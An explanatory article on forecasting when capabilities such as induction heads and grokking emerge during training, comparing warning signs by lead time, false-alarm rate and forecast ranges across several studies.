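Attention patterns, repetitive outputs and near-parallel hidden states can all begin to change before the loss drops. These changes are easy to find in a finished run, but to use one as a forecast, researchers would need to know how long before the drop it appears, how much that interval varies, and how often it appears in runs where the loss never drops.

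### What a forecast has to state

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, proposes a way to score such forecasts. The emergence time is the training step at which a capability first passes a fixed criterion, such as a set score on a copying test. A forecasting rule may use only the measurements up to the current step, and it may raise one alarm. Its lead time is

lead time = emergence time − alarm time

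An alarm raised after the capability emerges does not count as a successful prediction. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the rule raises an alarm, among those where the capability never appears. A forecast should also include a range of training steps for emergence, along with how often such ranges have contained the true emergence time.

The criterion for emergence has to be a fixed score. Howe at first defined emergence as reaching half of a run's highest score, but that definition failed on one public model because of a late outlier. Nobody could have applied it during training either, because a run's highest score isn't known until the run ends.

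Lead time is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, because a rule that raises an alarm at the first step of every run never misses and has the longest possible lead. A monitor can also have a low false-alarm rate but give little warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for broadly harmful behaviour that develops during further training of a language model. Its false-positive rate was only 2%, but its median lead was zero. Of 24 alarms, 16 came at the same step as the change and four came later.

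A forecast also needs a time limit, since nobody can refute a warning that a change will come eventually. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, make this point about tipping points in general. They add that a warning's usefulness depends on what people do in response and how much a wrong warning harms them.

An alarm in a run that ends without the capability may still be correct, because the capability might have appeared with more training. Howe therefore trained models that could not acquire it, either because it would not help them predict the training data or because they lacked a necessary layer.

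### Predicting from the training settings

Some forecasts need no measurements during training at all. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of updates U after which induction heads begin to form:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, and doubling the sequence length reduces it by 35%. Each update then contains twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens needed rises by 55% in the first case and 30% in the second.

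Formation was taken to start at the first bend in the strongest head's attention score. The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

The settings ranged from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. Over so wide a range, predictions can correlate highly with results and still have sizeable errors in single runs. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts step 390, or 820 million tokens. Howe found that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters still had almost no induction behaviour at 1.07 billion tokens, about 30% past the predicted point.

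Longer sequences make induction heads form earlier here, but Zucchet and colleagues found that longer contexts lengthened the plateau on a recall task. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer sequences supply more tokens per update and more repeated pairs of tokens, but also make the right token harder to find. In ordinary text, the first two effects seem to outweigh the third.

The formula leaves out repetition in the data, which affected whether the heads formed but not significantly when. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text and varied two quantities: the frequency with which a token recurs in a sequence, and the reliability with which the same token follows it again. They summarised the boundary between success and failure as

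reliability = 0.156 · frequency^−0.378

At a frequency of 10%, this gives a minimum reliability of 37%. That is slightly too strict, because heads formed at 30% reliability, but not at 10% or 20%.

The formula's main limitation is that it predicts the same time for every seed. The start of formation varied little across the three seeds that Aoyama and colleagues trained at each of six settings, so a single prediction may be good enough for planning. But the formula can't be used to determine whether a particular run is ahead or behind. It also leaves out the learning rate, which changed the emergence time in Howe's experiments.

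### A separate forecast for each seed

Howe tested whether an early-forming part of the induction circuit can predict when the plateau will end. The experiment used 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds. In their artificial language, each token made certain next tokens more likely, and parts of a sequence recurred at varying distances, a repetition that an induction circuit could exploit. Howe defined emergence as a 2-nat advantage in copying repeated material at two evaluations in a row. The warning threshold was a previous-token score of 0.10 in the first layer. This score measures how strongly a head attends to the preceding token.

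The capability emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe compared the alarm with two alternatives, using the rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the seeds in exactly the same order:

| Signal | Rank correlation with emergence time | Median lead, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score | 0.977 | 975 |
| Training loss falling below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 |
| Early improvement in copying | −0.03 | No useful timing |

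Howe chose the loss threshold in hindsight, picking the value that worked best. It ranked the seeds just as well, but only because the loss had already started to drop. In the worst case, the loss crossed the threshold 25 steps after emergence. A high rank correlation can therefore come from detecting the event as it happens.

The delay between the previous-token alarm and emergence varied only from 825 to 1,125 steps. Howe used 15 of the seeds to set the width of a forecast range and tested it on the other 15. The ranges were 300 steps wide and contained the emergence times of all 15 test seeds. Without the alarm, a range that covered every seed would have to be 1,750 steps wide. Most of the variation in emergence time between seeds must therefore arise before the previous-token head reaches the threshold.

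To measure the false-alarm rate, Howe trained ten models on the same language without repetition, and five models with only one layer. None triggered an alarm. In the models trained without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061.

Howe then applied the rule to new settings without changing it. The predicted range contained the emergence time in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in nine of ten runs with a different table of token pairs. The rule gave no false alarms in the three blocked runs at each setting.

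These tests are unusually careful, but they come from a single-author preprint about one capability in small models trained on synthetic data. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository before running the experiments but did not register them with an outside body. The samples are also small, so even if no alarm goes off in ten blocked runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

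### A language that triggers false alarms

The previous-token alarm worked partly because attending to the previous token had no other use in that language. The current token was enough to predict the next one, except where earlier material repeated. Howe therefore designed a language in which the previous token also helped to determine the next one, so a previous-token head is useful even if the model never learns induction.

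The alarm now went off falsely in all ten runs in which induction could not form, between steps 650 and 4,400. This is a serious problem for applying the method to ordinary text, where previous-token heads are probably also useful for something other than induction. The result also makes it more plausible that this other use is why the heads form so early in language models.

Howe fixed this by raising the alarm only when the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying both passed their thresholds at the same evaluation. Copying alone was also unreliable, with brief false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined test gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs in the new language or the ten models trained without repetition in the original language. In the new language, it ranked ten successful seeds in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

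The perfect ranking is hard to explain. If the previous-token head forms as early in successful runs as in blocked ones, the combined alarm goes off only once the copying signal appears, so its timing must depend mainly on that signal. Yet in the original language, early copying did not predict when induction would emerge. Howe does not explain the difference, and ten seeds are too few to rule out that the result depends on this particular language's design.

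### The warning comes late in the wait

The lead of about 975 steps is not a constant. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Howe looked back over 80 successful runs, including those with the new language and the combined alarm, and found a more stable relation. The alarm came after a median of 84.3% of the time to emergence, and always between 74% and 90%. The forecast then becomes

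emergence time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time

with a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. An alarm at step 5,000 predicts emergence at step 5,950, somewhere between steps 5,550 and 6,800. In a final test with a learning rate that Howe had not used before, all five runs fell within the range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time.

The new rule adapts to slower or faster training but is less precise. After an alarm at step 5,000, the original rule gives a range of 300 steps, and the new one gives 1,250. At the original settings, where alarms came at roughly step 5,500, the new range is nearly 1,400 steps, not much narrower than the 1,750 steps between the fastest and slowest seeds. The rule is therefore most useful at unfamiliar settings, where researchers don't yet know the typical emergence time.

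Five successes are also limited evidence that even a wide range is reliable. If the range contained the true time in only 60% of runs, all five runs would still fall within it about 8% of the time. The rule gives no warning during the first five-sixths of the wait. Before the warning, researchers know only that emergence is not imminent, provided that the rule never fails to give one.

Howe has no established explanation for the stable fraction, but hypothesizes that different things the model could learn compete for the gradient, and that this competition slows the precursor and the final capability by the same factor.

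### Spectral signs in larger models

Using previous-token attention as a warning sign requires researchers to know what to look for. A spectral measure could avoid this requirement because it tracks how a model's internal vectors spread across directions, regardless of what those directions represent.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu applied such a measure to three language models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. Each head's output for 2,000 sequences forms a matrix. From its singular values σᵢ, which give the strength of the output along each direction, one can calculate the participation ratio:

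PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

If the outputs lie along one direction, PR is 1. If they spread equally over ten, it is 10.

Xu examined ten checkpoints per model. The ratio had risen in all ten sampled induction heads by the time they met the criterion, but a useful warning would have to come earlier. The most selective head in Pythia 1B developed as follows:

| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Attention to the correct token, relative to others |
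|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48 | 172 |
| 300 billion | 28 | 182 |

The participation ratio had risen sharply by 0.54 billion tokens, and the head had passed the required relative attention of 50 by 6.3 billion, so Xu describes a twelvefold lead. Most of this lead may come from the wide spacing of the checkpoints. In a separate check at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found that the strongest head in the same model already had a relative attention of 125. If it was the same head, the lead was at most about fourfold.

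The measure also rises in heads that do not become induction heads. In heads that will attend mainly to the first token of a text, it rises two to four checkpoints before they do so. In previous-token heads, it rises at the same checkpoint as their attention pattern. A rise therefore suggests that a head is specialising but does not show what it will do. Xu selected the induction heads by their final function and then examined earlier checkpoints, so the study has no false-alarm rate. In Pythia 1B, the ratio also fell by half between the second and third rows of the table, which would make it difficult to choose a threshold.

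*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) develops another set of spectral warnings. Howe reports that the paper tests them on four kinds of transition but gives no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparison with a simple baseline. Howe's own experiments show why those numbers matter. On grokking runs, a label-free spectral measure at first seemed to give a warning 34,200 steps ahead. But in a confirmation test, it raised false alarms on new runs that could not generalise, and it turned out to be detecting mostly which runs Howe had modified.

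### Earlier alarms for grokking

Researchers have been trying to predict grokking for longer than they have been trying to predict the end of a loss plateau. Grokking is a delayed improvement on unseen examples, so studies of it can't show when a plateau in training loss will end, but researchers have had the same problems scoring their predictions.

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, found that the training loss often oscillates early in runs that later generalise. Across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, the strength of the oscillations over the first 400 steps showed a similar pattern to accuracy on unseen examples at step 10,000. This can help researchers decide which settings to train for longer, but it predicts only whether a model will generalise, not when. High learning rates also increased the oscillations without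 necessarily leading to grokking.

A signal that appears before generalisation in every run can still be useless for predicting when generalisation will happen. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the result of two gradient steps depends on the order of the batches. The order makes no difference if the loss surface is flat or evenly sloped. On a task of tracking how deeply brackets are nested, the order began to matter before the model generalised in every run where this onset could be detected. But at one learning rate, a model with an onset at step 1,000 generalised at step 44,000, while another with an onset at step 13,500 generalised sooner, at step 29,000. Across all learning rates, models generalised at 1.2 to 44 times the onset step. The corresponding range for Howe's alarm is 1.11 to 1.35.

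Xu reports that the measure's lead time over grokking follows a power law in the grokking time. Researchers can't use this relation directly as a forecast, because they would need to know the grokking time first. The measure also rose 30- to 50-fold in earlier control runs that did not generalise, which exceeds the tenfold rise that forms part of the threshold for onset.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a model will generalise from how evenly its hidden states vary across directions. The paper scores this evenness from 0 to 1 and estimates the remaining time from how far the score is above 0.61. The average lead was 12,370 steps, but the 95% range was 6,000 steps either way. The score also fell in MLPs that never generalised, so it would produce false alarms there.

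Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) reported lead times and false alarms together in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, two months before Howe claimed that no earlier work had scored forecasts this way. They tracked the probabilities that a transformer gave to 100 correct answers. They fitted a linear rule for how these probabilities changed over each short stretch of training, and raised an alarm when the rule fitted ten times worse than usual in two successive stretches.

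The alarm detected four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in half of the 12 runs that didn't. Lowering the threshold to five times the usual error and dropping the requirement for two stretches in a row caught all five runs but raised the false-alarm rate to 92%. On another group of seeds, the original rule detected no grokking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to seeds and present the measure as a way to locate fragile periods of training, not as a general warning system.

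### Which signs could work on a plateau?

The candidate signs differ in how much researchers have to know before they can use them:

| Sign | Must researchers know the circuit in advance? | Does it indicate when the loss will drop? | Has anyone scored it on a plateau or on induction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | No | Only as the drop begins | Yes, Howe |
| Size of the gradient | No | Probably not much earlier than the loss | Apparently not |
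| Repetition | No | Not consistently across tasks | Apparently not |
| Representation collapse | No | Possibly, on some tasks | Apparently not |
| Attention progress | Yes, including the correct positions | Probably | Apparently not |
| An earlier part of the circuit | Yes, at least that part | Yes, for induction | Yes, Howe |

The size of the gradient tells researchers little that the loss curve doesn't, because under plain gradient descent it determines how fast the loss falls. Sparse parity suggests that how consistently the gradient points in the same direction from batch to batch could be more informative. Researchers could measure this consistency without knowing the relevant positions, but they would have to separate a faint signal from much larger noise. Some consistent gradients might also lead only to a partial solution.

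A decline in repetition is a poor general predictor of when a plateau will end. It would give no warning of the drop in loss on the prefix-sum task, where neighbouring repeats never become common. When a model learns to reorder tokens, the warning would come very early. In language models, the decline may mean only that the model has moved from using single-token frequencies to using token pairs.

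Collapse also appears on the prefix-sum task, so it might be used to predict the plateau's end within a family of similar tasks. This would require the similarity between hidden states to always begin falling at about the same fraction of the plateau. Gopalani and Hu show the order of these events on single tasks, but their results don't establish a lead time. One could train 30 seeds on the moving-window sum, record when the similarity first falls below a fixed value, and compare the resulting ranking of seeds and lead time with those from a loss threshold.

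Attention progress is a better candidate, because changing attention also changes the length of the plateau. The same 30 runs could show whether it rises earlier in seeds whose plateaus end earlier. But calculating it requires knowing where the finished model will attend. On a new task, researchers could use a more general measure, such as how concentrated each head's attention is. That would probably produce more false alarms, since a head can concentrate on the wrong tokens, as in the vision transformers trained on two-step tasks.

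A test of any of these signs would also need runs that can't succeed. An easy control, like Howe's language without repetition, would replace the moving-window sums with random numbers, which would remove any reason to attend to particular inputs. A harder control would keep a reason to attend to the correct inputs but make the addition impossible to learn, for instance by removing the MLP and letting the model lower its loss slightly by using those inputs in some other way. If attention progress rose there too, predicting the end of the plateau from it would require a second signal, as it did with the previous-token score.

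### Unknown precursors and single runs

Induction is unusually favourable for prediction because researchers had worked out its circuit years before Howe's experiments and knew that a previous-token head normally forms first. Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Finding one usually requires studying a model that already has the capability, which is too late to predict when the first model will acquire it. Researchers could find the circuit in a smaller model beforehand, but this would help only if the larger model learns the same solution.

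The heads that make up a known circuit can change during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu compared the heads that first met the criterion for induction with those that met it at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads in either group belonged to both. OLMoE's two strongest early heads attended to the correct token 165 and 156 times as strongly as to others, but these ratios later fell to 3 and 1. A monitor that followed only the final heads would have missed them. Tracking whichever head in a layer is strongest at each checkpoint avoids this problem.

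Capabilities can also weaken after they emerge, which a forecast of first emergence does not predict. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, Howe found that the best induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

Results from public models support the expected order of events but don't test the forecast. Howe found that in five versions of Pythia, the precursor had already formed at 1.07 billion tokens, one checkpoint before induction appeared. In OLMo, the precursor had formed at 8 billion tokens and induction had appeared by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens has only the precursor, and the next one in the comparison is at 21 billion, which leaves an unhelpfully wide gap.

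*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, so Howe goes too far in arguing that such models can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds because each has only one run per setting. The spacing of the checkpoints is a more basic obstacle. Pythia has none between steps 512 and 1,000, when induction appears, so every seed would seem to acquire it at the same time. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found Pythia's checkpoints too sparse to follow the process and trained a small transformer with frequent checkpoints instead.

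The ten seeds could still be useful for studying capabilities that appear later in training, such as repeating a string. Researchers could check whether attention patterns at early checkpoints predict which seeds succeed first, and how often the same patterns appear in seeds that fail. The patterns in a failed seed might have correctly predicted a success that would have come with more training, but the comparison would at least use models trained on ordinary text.

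A developer training one very large model has no such comparison. Howe suggests measuring false alarms on smaller models that can't acquire the capability, some of them trained on data that reward the precursor for another reason. The range of lead times would have to come from small successful runs. Neither measurement is guaranteed to hold for the large model. Howe varied model width only from 256 to 320, and although model size had no significant effect on when induction heads began to form, larger Pythia models learned to repeat a string earlier on average. One correct alarm in a single large run would also be weak evidence that the method works at that scale, because a rule that always raises an alarm would have been correct too.
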